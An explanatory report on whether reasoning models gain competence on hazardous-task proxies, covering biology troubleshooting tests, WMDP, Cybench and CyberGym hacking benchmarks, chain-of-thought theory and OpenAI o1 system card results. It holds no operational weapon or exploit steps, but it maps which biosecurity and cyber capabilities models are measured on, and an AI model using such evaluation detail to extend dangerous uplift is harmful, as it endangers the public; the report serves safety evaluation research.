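# Whether test-time reasoning raises competence on hazardous technical tasks

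## Reasoning models, hazardous tasks and the tests used to measure them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of thought, or intermediate text, before it answers, whereas a chat model answers directly. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model to reach a wide audience, in September 2024, and by 2026 every major developer had its own. Reasoning models beat chat models by wide margins at mathematics and programming, but that does not show they are also better at the technical work behind a biological weapon, a chemical weapon or a break-in to a computer network. Researchers cannot test this skill directly, so they use stand-ins such as laboratory protocols with a planted mistake, virology exam questions and deliberately vulnerable servers.

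### How a reasoning model differs from a chat model

The o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024), the safety report published alongside the model, attributes the model's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a scoring rule rewards the attempts that reach a good result, and training makes the kind of text that led to those results more likely. This works best where a program can check the result, so developers rely on mathematics problems with known answers and on code that can be tested. Because the reward depends on the result, the intermediate text can take any form that leads to a good one. OpenAI reports that the o1 models learned in this way to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

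The distinction between chat models and reasoning models is somewhat blurred. A chat model will also write out its steps if a user asks, and developers also train chat models with reinforcement learning, mostly to produce responses that people prefer to read. Reasoning models differ in that they have been trained so that a long chain of thought improves their answers.

Developers at first released chat models and reasoning models separately. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for instance, published V3 as a chat model and R1 as a reasoning model. Many later models instead have a thinking mode, a setting that turns the long chain of thought on or off or caps its length. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk assessment of 18 models, covers several of these, including Alibaba's Qwen-3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A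 thinking mode makes it easier to isolate the effect of reasoning because the underlying model stays the same, whereas V3 and R1 differ in their training as well as in how much they write. The comparison is still imperfect, because a model with thinking switched off has also been through reasoning training, and some of the benefit may survive in its short answers.

### Longer chains, more steps, more attempts

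Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, as opposed to the computation used to train it. The simplest way to use more of it is to have the model write a longer chain of thought before giving a single answer.

An agent, which is a model that acts in a loop with tools, can also use extra compute to take more steps. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) built such a loop for hacking exercises. The model issues a command, a Linux machine runs it, and the output goes into the model's memory before the next command. These steps can give the model information that it could not get by thinking longer, such as the error message from a failed command. Testers usually cap the loop by the number of rounds or by a token budget. OpenAI, for example, allowed o1 up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. A token budget limits how much text, counted in word pieces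 called tokens, the model may process or produce on one attempt.

A tester can also run the model several times on the same task. Under pass@12, a task counts as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a model that succeeds 5% of the time would score about 46% over 12 attempts. Real gains are smaller because attempts at the same task tend to fail for the same reason. Consensus@32 instead takes the most common of 32 answers, which helps only when the model gives the right answer more often than any other. When a wrong answer is more common, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to be chosen.

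A result on one kind of hazardous task does not automatically carry over to the others. An intruder can see at once whether an exploit worked, so 12 quick attempts are nearly as useful as the pass@12 score (the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds) would suggest. Someone whose cell culture has died may need days at the bench to test each of 12 explanations, so the quality of the first answer matters far more.

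Repeated attempts can also raise a score without a reasoning model. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) ran four different agent programs on GPT-4.1, a chat model. Each reproduced fewer than 10% of the software flaws in the test, but together they reproduced 18.5%.

Settings vary even on a single test. On the Cybench exercises, Shanghai AI Lab gave each model one run of at most 30 messages, while the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The two sets of scores are therefore not directly comparable.

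### Competence, compliance and uplift

Competence is how well a model can do a task when it attempts it. Compliance is whether the model attempts the task or refuses. Uplift is how much better people do with the model than without it. Each can change while the other two stay the same.

Suppose a model diagnoses failed loaves, and it gives home bakers uplift because those who use it bake better bread than those who don't. The developer trains it further, and it now finds the fault in 60 test cases out of 100, up from 40, but the extra 20 all concern industrial ovens. Its competence has risen, while its compliance and the uplift it gives home bakers are unchanged. Next the developer adds a rule against advising commercial bakeries. Compliance falls, but a copy of the model without the rule still solves 60 cases, so competence is unchanged, as is the uplift for home bakers. Then somebody publishes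 a good free baking guide, and uplift drops to zero because people without the model now bake as well as people with it, even though the model hasn't changed.

Test scores can easily mix up competence and compliance. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* describes "soft refusals" from one of the models it tested, which gave high-level advice on strategy when asked to solve a hacking exercise but never took the steps. A scoring program records that as a failure of skill. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in the reasoning model o4-mini, which often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, and they suspect its safety training is the cause. In comparisons with chat models, a reasoning model with stricter safety training can therefore look less competent than it is.

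One remedy is to test a pre-mitigation model, a research version without the final safety training, as OpenAI did for many of its o1 tests. Another is to score knowledge and refusal separately by putting harmful requests in their own test, where the correct response is to decline. Shanghai AI Lab did this for biology and chemistry.

Measuring uplift requires human participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted real laboratory tasks, some with language models and others with only the internet. Such trials are slow and expensive, so most of the evidence about reasoning concerns only the models' competence.

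### Tests of knowledge and planning

Planning means putting the stages of a project into a workable order and foreseeing what each will need. Two tests assessed plans on paper. In one, OpenAI used long written questions covering the creation of a biological threat from first idea to release, and a second model graded the answers against a rubric. In the other, 46 biology experts compared model answers with good answers by other experts and judged which was more accurate, easier to understand and easier to carry out in a laboratory.

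Planning requires knowledge, and the standard public test of hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Later work, such as *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), uses a smaller version of about 3,670 questions, with some 1,270 in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. Because the test is public, its makers removed sensitive material, and the remaining questions cover knowledge that leads up to or is closely related to dangerous knowledge. They kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private set. The two models they tested scored about the same on this set as on the public questions, which gives some support for using the public questions as a proxy.

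The human baseline for the biology part of WMDP comes from only two experts, who scored 60.5% working for up to a week without outside resources, according to Shanghai AI Lab. Every model in the lab's assessment scored higher, including a small chat model, so WMDP has little room left to show a difference.

Li and colleagues point out that a low score probably means a model lacks the knowledge to help, but a high score does not mean it is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. Reasoning training might improve exactly that ability. Their original scoring method could not have detected the improvement, because it takes whichever of the four letters the model rates most probable as the answer, before the model generates any text.

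### Tests of protocol design and troubleshooting

A protocol is a written laboratory procedure. Designing one means writing or adapting it for a purpose, and troubleshooting means finding why a procedure failed and how to fix it. Both draw on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and seldom write down. Biosecurity researchers care about troubleshooting in particular because they expect failed experiments, more than missing instructions, to stop an amateur.

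ProtocolQA is the multiple-choice troubleshooting part of LAB-Bench, a suite of biology research tasks. Each question presents a published protocol with an error added, describes the disappointing result and offers several possible fixes. Experts score 79%. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions so that the model had to supply the fix itself, then gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and at least a year of laboratory experience. The median scientist scored 42%, and the group's consensus answers scored 57%. The two scores come from different groups of people, so the format may not explain the whole drop, but a list of options clearly makes the questions much easier. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that LABBench2, the 2026 revision of the suite, has also moved to free-response tasks.

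BioLP-Bench appears harder. Each of its 800 cases is a protocol with a deliberate error that would ruin the experiment, and the model must identify that error while ignoring harmless ones. A second model grades the answer. Experts score 38.4%, but they needed only a bachelor's degree in a relevant field and hands-on experience, a lower standard than OpenAI's, which was a PhD.

ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench do not always rank models alike, though one would expect them to. In Shanghai AI Lab's results, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 beat o4-mini by 12 points on ProtocolQA but trailed it by 24 on BioLP-Bench. A gain on either test alone is therefore weak evidence of better troubleshooting in general.

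The Virology Capabilities Test deals more closely with the pathogens that worry biosecurity specialists, though it leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Virology experts developed and reviewed its 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Of these, 172 depend on an image. Experts score 21.1% on the other 107, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report treats the test as a measure of practical knowledge and does not claim that it measures the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

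These tests all concern finding faults, whereas *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tests design. The model receives a scientist's request and a published protocol, and has to extend or modify the protocol and justify the changes. The benchmark has 149 tasks from 96 protocols across nine areas of laboratory biology. A grading model checks each rubric criterion separately.

### Tests of offensive security

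The most common test of hacking skill is the capture-the-flag task, in which the player recovers a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. Scoring is easy and leaves little room for dispute. OpenAI has its own set of over a hundred of these tasks, sorted into high-school, collegiate and professional levels.

Cybench is the public set that other developers use most. Zhang and colleagues took its 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024, and a model scores on a task only if it gets the flag. Each task lists the time the first successful team needed in the original competition, from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, instead of an average human score. These times therefore reflect the fastest teams among people who chose to compete.

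CyberGym tests agents on much larger programs than competition puzzles do. It uses 1,507 real past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, and the median project has almost 390,000 lines of code. In the main task, the agent receives the code from before the repair and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. Wang and colleagues run that input on the old and repaired versions, and count the flaw as reproduced if only the old version crashes. Other settings give the agent less information (the code alone) or more (up to the repair itself). The reference solutions come from an automated bug-finding system run by Google, so they don't provide a human baseline.

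A real intrusion chains many such steps. A cyber range is a simulated network where a model can safely attempt a multi-step attack. PACEBench, which Shanghai AI Lab used, includes small ranges. In one scenario, the agent has to find the single vulnerable machine among harmless ones. In the longest, it must break into one part of a network and use that foothold to reach the next. Unlike a single puzzle, a range tests whether an agent can keep pursuing a goal over a long run.

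### Percentage points and relative gains

A model that goes from 2% to 6% on a test and one that goes from 60% to 64% both gain four percentage points, but the first triples its score while the second raises its score by only about 7%. Percentage points are the safer unit for most comparisons, although they can obscure improvement near the top of a scale, where going from 90% to 95% halves the number of errors.

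Published reports are not always clear about which they mean. OpenAI gives o1 59% on a set of virology questions and calls this an "uplift of 18%" over the chat model GPT-4o. If those are points, GPT-4o scored 41%; if the gain is relative, it scored 50%. (The word "uplift" there also refers to a gap between two models, with no people involved.)

Guessing also makes gains on multiple-choice tests harder to interpret. Guessing alone gives 25% on WMDP, so a rise from 30% to 40% triples the margin over chance, from 5 points to 15.

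Small tests are also noisy. Cybench has 40 tasks, so solving one more raises a model's score by 2.5 percentage points. If the tasks are treated as a random sample, the score of a model that solves eight has a standard error of about six percentage points, and a difference of one or two tasks between thinking on and thinking off could easily be luck.

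## Why extra reasoning should help with some tasks and not others

Noisy scores are easier to interpret if we already have a reason to expect gains on some tasks and not others. Extra reasoning can help a model do more sequential computation, split a problem into parts, catch its own mistakes and recall facts it has stored. Tasks differ in how much they need each of these. Extra reasoning cannot supply information that the model lacks and cannot work out, and most of the predictions below follow from that limit.

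### More serial computation than one pass allows

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. A model with 60 layers performs about 60 sequential rounds of computation before it produces a token, with many operations running in parallel within each round. If it has to answer immediately, it may not be able to solve a problem that needs 200 dependent steps. A chain of thought avoids this limit because each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, so each step can use the result of the one before it.

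Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* that writing out the working helps transformers evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve sets of linear equations. Assuming TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a claim about complexity classes that is unproven but widely believed, no transformer of fixed depth can answer all such problems directly unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. A transformer that writes out its working can evaluate arithmetic expressions of any length with five layers and solve the equations with four. The difficulty of these problems depends much more on how much of the arithmetic has to wait for earlier results than on the total amount of arithmetic.

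The number of steps matters too. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a transformer gains as its chain grows relative to the input length *n*:

- With about log *n* steps it gains very little, and they could not name a concrete problem where so few would help.
- With about *n* steps it can simulate any finite-state machine, a system that moves between a fixed set of states according to what it reads next.
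- With about *n*² steps it can decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links.
- If the number of steps can be any polynomial in *n*, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reached a similar conclusion using circuits. An August 2026 overview, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, still makes the same distinction between models with and without a chain of thought.

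Finite-state machines and route-finding resemble parts of the hazardous tasks. Following a long protocol means keeping track of what each step did to a sample, and planning an intrusion means finding a chain of machines that leads to the target. But the theorems concern inputs that grow without limit and networks with ideal parameters. They show that a solution exists, not that training will find it, and a large model may be able to handle a ten-step protocol in a single pass. The theorems give a reason to expect gains on long problems with dependent steps, but they don't predict how large those gains will be.

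### Breaking a problem into parts

Feng and colleagues also showed that a transformer with a chain of thought can carry out dynamic programming, which solves small subproblems in order and uses their answers to solve later ones. In their experiments, which included two classic problems of this type, small transformers that had to answer directly mostly scored below 60%. Transformers trained on worked solutions learned to solve the problems reliably, including some longer than those in training.

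It is less clear that real models gain much from just dividing a problem into steps. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested this separately from carrying out the steps. Models turned mathematics problems into short Python programs and logic problems into formal statements. They then answered straight from this plan, worked through it step by step, or passed it to software that executed it. For many models and datasets, having the plan accounted for only a small part of the gain. Working through it accounted for more, and using software to execute it worked best in most settings.

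"Planning" here means translating a question into formal terms, which is much narrower than ordering the stages of a project, and Sprague and colleagues largely excluded long-horizon planning. Their result still matters for hacking tests, because an agent that can run code can use it for calculations whether or not it is a reasoning model. A long chain of thought should therefore be less of an advantage on those tests.

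The same study contains the best-known survey of where chain of thought helps. Sprague and colleagues collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers at three 2024 conferences. Writing out steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose from 56.1 to 56.8. They also ran 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the improvement came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the response.

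The survey's results would imply that reasoning helps with dilutions but hardly at all with virology, though this may not hold for current models. The survey covers chat models that users had asked to think step by step, and developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to make use of long chains of reasoning.

### Catching mistakes

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, a model gets each one wrong 5% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the plan. If the errors are independent, the chance of an error-free plan is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the model then reviews its work and corrects 60% of its errors, the error rate per step falls to 2% and the chance of an error-free plan rises to 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If the model can't recognise its errors, the chance stays at 36% however long it thinks.

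This assumes that review introduces no new errors. If the model also turns 1% of its correct steps into wrong ones, the 67% becomes 55%, and at a little over 3% review no longer helps. A second pass that caught 60% of the remaining errors would raise the 67% to 85%, but a model that missed an error once will probably miss it again for the same reason.

So a great deal depends on the share of errors that the model catches, which should vary with the kind of error. The model can find a slip in a calculation by redoing the sum, because the slip leaves a contradiction in the text. It can't find a false belief about how long a reagent keeps in this way, because everything it writes afterwards agrees with that belief. Feedback from outside can expose both kinds of error, since it doesn't depend on what the model believes. For example, a faulty program can crash even when the model thinks it is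 correct. If the environment exposed 95% of the errors in time to fix them, the 20-step plan would succeed about 95% of the time.

OpenAI reports that its o1 models learned to recognise their mistakes, which fits mathematics and code, where contradictions are easy to find. On factual questions, there is some evidence that reasoning can reinforce mistakes instead. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) found that gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, turned tentative guesses into confident answers as it invented details to support them in its chains of thought. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the final wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the chain at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. It came earlier only relative to the length of the chain, which had grown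 more than eightfold, so the paper's conclusion that wrong answers come earlier when the model thinks for longer does not hold in absolute terms. The model seems to have spent most of the extra text going back over a guess it had already made.

*TIME* (2025), a benchmark for reasoning about dates and sequences of events, also supports this. Reasoning models consistently beat their non-reasoning counterparts on its logical questions but not on finding the right event in a text. After retrieving the wrong information, they sometimes repeated the same reasoning without making progress.

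### Bringing stored facts to the surface

Two studies from 2026 show that extra reasoning helps reasoning models recall single facts. Based on the 2024 survey, one would have expected no gain, because recalling a fact takes no calculation.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model, with thinking switched off, could supply it when given the passage that originally preceded it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but could not be recalled directly, and at most about 20%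 of those that were not stored.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared the same models with thinking on and off to find out why thinking helps. Part of the benefit came from the extra computation alone. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA rose to 26.2%, from 20.6% with thinking off. More filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens, after which performance declined. In comparisons over as many as 100 attempts per question, filler never produced the full benefit of real reasoning.

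The rest of the benefit comes from recalling related facts. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name with thinking off. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. The researchers then removed the statement naming the tenth king and gave the model the remaining facts as context, with thinking off. It still answered correctly. Filler text of the same length didn't help. This seems relevant to laboratory questions, where recalling what a reagent does might help the model recall how it fails.

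The facts a model recalls can also be wrong. On the SimpleQA questions, 41.4% of chains containing only correct facts ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of chains containing at least one false fact. Harder questions produce both false facts and wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared chains for the same question. The difference persisted but looked much smaller. Their fitted slope was 0.84, where 1 would mean no effect, but sampling noise alone would put it somewhat below 1.

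Zhao and colleagues appear to contradict all this, since they claim in their title that test-time scaling does not work for knowledge. The disagreement is mostly about which comparison to make. In their main experiments, they made 14 reasoning models think for longer. For most models, the extra length brought no consistent gain. For example, o4-mini's chains grew more than eightfold, but its accuracy barely moved. But they also compared thinking on with thinking off, using SimpleQA and FRAMES, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

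| Model | SimpleQA, thinking off | SimpleQA, thinking on | FRAMES, thinking off | FRAMES, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 14.6% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 22.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 16.9% | 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 50.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 8.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 8.6% | 18.3% |

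GPT-5 doubled its SimpleQA score with fewer than 500 tokens of thinking per question. Most of the retrieval therefore seems to happen within a short chain of thought, and a long one adds little. The two small Qwen models gained nothing on SimpleQA, probably because they had not stored the answers, but they roughly doubled their scores on FRAMES.

These gains also partly reflect changes in how often a model answers. Zhao and colleagues told most of the models to say "I don't know" when unsure, and GPT-5 declined to answer 75% of the FRAMES questions with thinking off. On the SimpleQA questions that each model attempted, accuracy rose with thinking on from 45% to 74% for GPT-5, but only from 30% to 32% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nearly all of Gemini's apparent gain therefore came from answering more often. Differences in how often models answer can distort a comparison just as refusals do, and a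 benchmark that reports only accuracy will not show them.

### The limit on what thinking can add

Zhao and colleagues also offer a proof that thinking alone cannot supply missing facts. Let *A* be the correct answer to a question *c*, *p* the trained model and *R* the model's final response. If the model has no outside source, everything it writes depends only on the question, the model itself and chance. It follows that

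I(*A*; *R* | *c*) ≤ I(*A*; *p* | *c*),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The response can't reveal more about the answer than the model's parameters already contain. If there are *m* equally likely answers, the chance of a wrong response is at least 1 − (I(*A*; *p* | *c*) + log 2) / log *m*. For a fact with 1,000 possible answers about which the model has learned nothing, that works out at 90% or more, regardless of how long it thinks.

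The proof covers "arbitrary facts", such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody could infer from anything else. It does not rule out deriving a new conclusion from stored knowledge.

Whether extra reasoning helps can depend on whether the model can search for information. Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini with and without a search tool on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about hard-to-find information. With the tool, more test-time compute raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without it, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged, and wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

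### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

More thinking can also lower accuracy on questions a model would otherwise get right. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks built to provoke this. In the simplest, the prompt says that the user has, for instance, an apple and an orange, adds several irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% with long reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when the prompt contained five irrelevant statements. OpenAI's o3 was more stable. In their chains of thought, models considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

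DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell with longer reasoning in a test that let the model determine the length. Gema and colleagues ranked five responses to each question from shortest to longest, so the fall cannot be explained by hard questions producing longer reasoning. But confusion could still have caused the longer reasoning, rather than resulted from it. The evidence for Claude Opus 4 is stronger because its accuracy also fell when the researchers set the thinking budget.

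Longer reasoning also hurt performance on logic puzzles with many linked clues and on a prediction task, where models drifted from a sensible starting assumption towards misleading patterns. Giving a few worked examples largely fixed the problem on the prediction task. The researchers found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. They designed their tasks to produce failures, so the results show that the problem exists but provide little evidence of how common it is, and newer models may cope better. Training may also affect whether longer reasoning helps. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that longer reasoning went from hurting to helping models that process sound when training rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the final answer. Even then, the best chains were only 35–40 tokens long.

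Real troubleshooting involves many distractors. A failed experiment comes with pages of details unrelated to the failure, and BioLP-Bench's protocols contain harmless errors by design.

### What to expect from each kind of task

Reasoning should add little on multiple-choice tests of recall such as WMDP, because seeing the options already makes the answer easier to retrieve. Calderon and colleagues found that models struggled to answer reversed questions from memory, but could choose the right answer from a list as well as they could for ordinary questions. Gains should be larger when the model has to produce the fact itself. In either format, most of the benefit should come from turning reasoning on, and extending it should add little more.

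Extra reasoning should help more with troubleshooting from written information. The prompt contains the protocol and the disappointing result, so the model can check quantities, compare steps and eliminate explanations. Many faults also contradict something else in the text, so review can catch them. If thinking raised WMDP scores as much as ProtocolQA scores, that would count against this account, unless WMDP's calculation questions explained the gain.

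The effect of reasoning on written plans is harder to predict. Plans have many dependent stages, which should make reasoning useful, but every later check can miss a mistaken assumption made at the start. Sprague and colleagues saw only a mild improvement on a test of free-form responses when chat models planned before writing. A grader may also reward a plan for being thorough even if it would not work.

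Extra reasoning should help most where the environment gives feedback, as in hacking exercises, because each result provides information the model could not get by thinking alone. The BrowseComp-Plus result supports this, although searching documents differs from attacking a server. However, a chat model in the same loop reads the same error messages and can run the same code, so feedback should raise its score as well. The advantage of a reasoning model depends on whether it makes better use of each message. Zhao and colleagues also cite work by Cuadron and colleagues, who found that too much internal reasoning makes agents less effective. Laboratory feedback is slower, and a person has to observe it and describe it correctly.

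Reasoning should help little on tasks that depend on tacit knowledge absent from the training data. If nobody has written down how a procedure goes wrong in practice, the model has nothing to retrieve, and its mistakes will look correct when it reviews its work.

### Whether a model can work out tacit knowledge

Practical know-how is seldom written down, but some of it appears in theses, equipment manuals and forum posts, a sentence at a time, and a large model may have been trained on all of them. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read Wikipedia pages in their sample but could directly recall only 63.3% of them. Thinking improved recall of these rare facts by about 20 points, compared with 11 for facts from the most-read pages. If laboratory know-how is similar, it is the kind of knowledge that reasoning should help with most.

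Some know-how may also follow from first principles. A person who has never baked but knows that heat kills yeast can work out that boiling water will spoil the dough. Physics and chemistry constrain such know-how, so it is not arbitrary like a birthday, and the information limit does not rule out deriving it. The closest measurement is the small share of facts that Calderon's models had apparently not stored but could produce with thinking on. Calderon treats these cases as unreliable, since some may be lucky guesses and others stored facts that the test missed.

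The objection seems right for know-how that someone has put into words, or that can be inferred from what has been. It is weaker for manual and perceptual skills, such as judging by touch when dough is ready. Even an accurate description of the right texture may not let a beginner recognise it. Inference also tends to produce several plausible explanations for a failure, and choosing between them may still take an experiment. Wikipedia is also an easy test, because even its least-read pages state their facts plainly.

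Questions on the Virology Capabilities Test draw on practical experience more than textbook knowledge. If extra reasoning raises scores there as much as on ordinary protocol questions, that would strengthen the case that models can infer practical know-how. But a written test can only include know-how that an expert managed to put into writing, so even a large gain wouldn't show whether reasoning helps with the rest.

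## What developers reported when chat models gave way to reasoning models

Developers ran many of these tests themselves as they moved from chat models to reasoning models, and they published the results in system cards. OpenAI's cards for the o1 models are the most useful, because the company also gave many of the tests to its chat model GPT-4o. It published one card in September 2024 for o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, and another in December for the finished o1. The o1 models beat GPT-4o on most of the written biology tests, roughly tied with it on two, and struggled with tasks that required tools.

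### Written biology tests

OpenAI's o1 scored 59% on 350 multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, supplied by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. OpenAI calls this an 18% improvement over GPT-4o. Its deep research model, a version of o3 built for web browsing, later scored 62% on the same questions, which OpenAI's *Deep research system card* reports as a 21% improvement over GPT-4o. Both improvements are almost certainly in percentage points, because subtracting them gives GPT-4o the same score of 41% each time, whereas relative gains would give it two different scores. People average 40%, according to OpenAI (2025), so GPT-4o already scored about as well as they did.

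The table shows the gains on this and the other written tests. GPT-4o's scores for virology and BioLP-Bench come from the same kind of subtraction.

| Test | Format | GPT-4o | Gain with o1-preview or o1, in points | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 41% | 18 | 40% (average) |
| ProtocolQA | Multiple choice | 57% | 16 to 24 | 79% |
| ProtocolQA | Written answer | – | 6 to 8 | 42% (median) |
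| BioLP-Bench | Written answer | about 20% | 13 to 16 | 38% |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple choice | 67% | 0 to 2 | 57% (median) |
| Tacit knowledge | Written answer | – | at least 11 | – |
| Cloning scenarios | Multiple choice | 39% | −3 to 0 | about 60% |

On ProtocolQA, the gain depended on the format. When the models could choose from a list of fixes, OpenAI found a gain of 16 points for a near-final version of o1-preview and 24 for the final one. When they had to supply the fix themselves, o1-preview and o1 gained only 8 points over GPT-4o. Reasoning may help more with a list because the model can use it to rule out bad options, whereas an open question requires it to think of the fault first. In its card for the small reasoning model o3-mini, OpenAI (2025) reports a score of 23% on the open-ended version and says that o1 did about as well, so GPT-4o probably scored about 15%. That is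 a large relative gain, but o1 still scored little more than half the human median.

The o1 models came closer to human experts on BioLP-Bench, where o1-preview scored 36% and o1 33–34%, compared with 38.4% for experts. A few weeks later, o3-mini reached the expert score. On the written ProtocolQA, the o1 models were only about halfway to matching experts. The BioLP-Bench experts needed fewer qualifications, but that doesn't explain why the models' own scores differed so much between the two benchmarks.

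OpenAI had two tests of tacit knowledge, both built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The multiple-choice test covers things that only people who work in the field or have tried the protocol are likely to know. GPT-4o and the safety-trained version of o1-preview both scored 66.7%, while the pre-mitigation version of o1-preview scored 69.1%. In September, OpenAI called that difference non-trivial. In January, it reported that o3-mini had the top score, 68%, but that all its models performed about equally.

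The second test has 50 open questions about problems that virologists and molecular biologists had met in their careers. The o1 models scored at least 11 points higher on it than GPT-4o, which is some evidence that reasoning models are better at supplying know-how that is hard to find in writing. But 11 points is five or six questions, and a score near 50% on a test of that length has a standard error of about seven points. OpenAI treats the result as context because the answers are open-ended. The contrast between the two tests fits the expectation that thinking helps more when a model has to produce a fact than when it can pick one from a list. ProtocolQA shows the opposite pattern, so format alone can't explain where the gains occurred.

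The cloning results fit the theory less well. GPT-4o and three of the four o1 versions each got 13 of the 33 questions right, and the fourth got 12. A long chain of thought should have helped, because the questions ask about the end product of a multi-step procedure for cutting and joining DNA, in which each step depends on the one before. Biologists use specialized software for these problems, and the models may have failed at exact operations on long sequences however carefully they planned them. The consensus@32 scoring could also have hidden some progress, since right answers don't count while they are still in the minority.

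Outside biology, o1 beat GPT-4o by 20 points on 222 multiple-choice questions about nuclear engineering. That gain is larger than one would expect on a test of recall, although some topics, such as reactor physics, can involve calculation. WMDP would be the obvious check, and OpenAI ran the benchmark's biology and chemistry parts on the o1 models but published neither result. It also left out a test on the structure of organic molecules, so the system cards contain almost no figures for chemistry alone.

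### Experts' judgements

The pre-mitigation o1 models did well on four of the five stages covered by OpenAI's long written questions about creating a biological threat, often far better than GPT-4o. They did badly on the first stage, coming up with the idea. A pre-mitigation version of o1-preview graded the answers. OpenAI checked its grades against those of a biosecurity expert, but a model may still favour answers that resemble its own.

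The comparison with human answers avoids that problem because biologists judged it. The human experts had used the internet, and OpenAI drew from only the three best answers to each question. The figures below show how often the judges preferred the model's answer. Those for GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview come from the September card, which had 44 judges and 5,575 comparisons. Those for o1 come from the December card, which had 46 judges.

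| Judged on | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.5% | 67.4% | 72.4% | 75% |
| Ease of understanding | 61.2% | 50.6% | 69.5% | 69% |
| Ease of carrying out in a laboratory | 54.1% | 79.6% | 74.3% | 80% |

GPT-4o already matched the experts on accuracy. The o1 models did much better than the experts, and this is the clearest improvement in either card on anything resembling planning. But the judges read the procedures without trying them, so "ease of carrying out" reflects only their impression. The o1-mini results are a reason for caution, because judges found its answers no easier to understand than the experts' but preferred them 80% of the time for ease of execution. The judges may have been responding to detail. Outside testers told OpenAI that o1-preview was more convincing than GPT-4o in some fields because its answers were more detailed, and OpenAI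 warned that this could lead people to trust its mistakes.

In a separate exercise, six biologists spent a week answering the long questions with o1's help. All six said it sped up their searches, and two said it gave them significant help with information they would not have found online. They also found that it sometimes invented details. OpenAI had reported almost the same results for o1-preview. Its users added that it often made up citations and had trouble with the details of very long protocols, and some preferred the internet for narrow questions.

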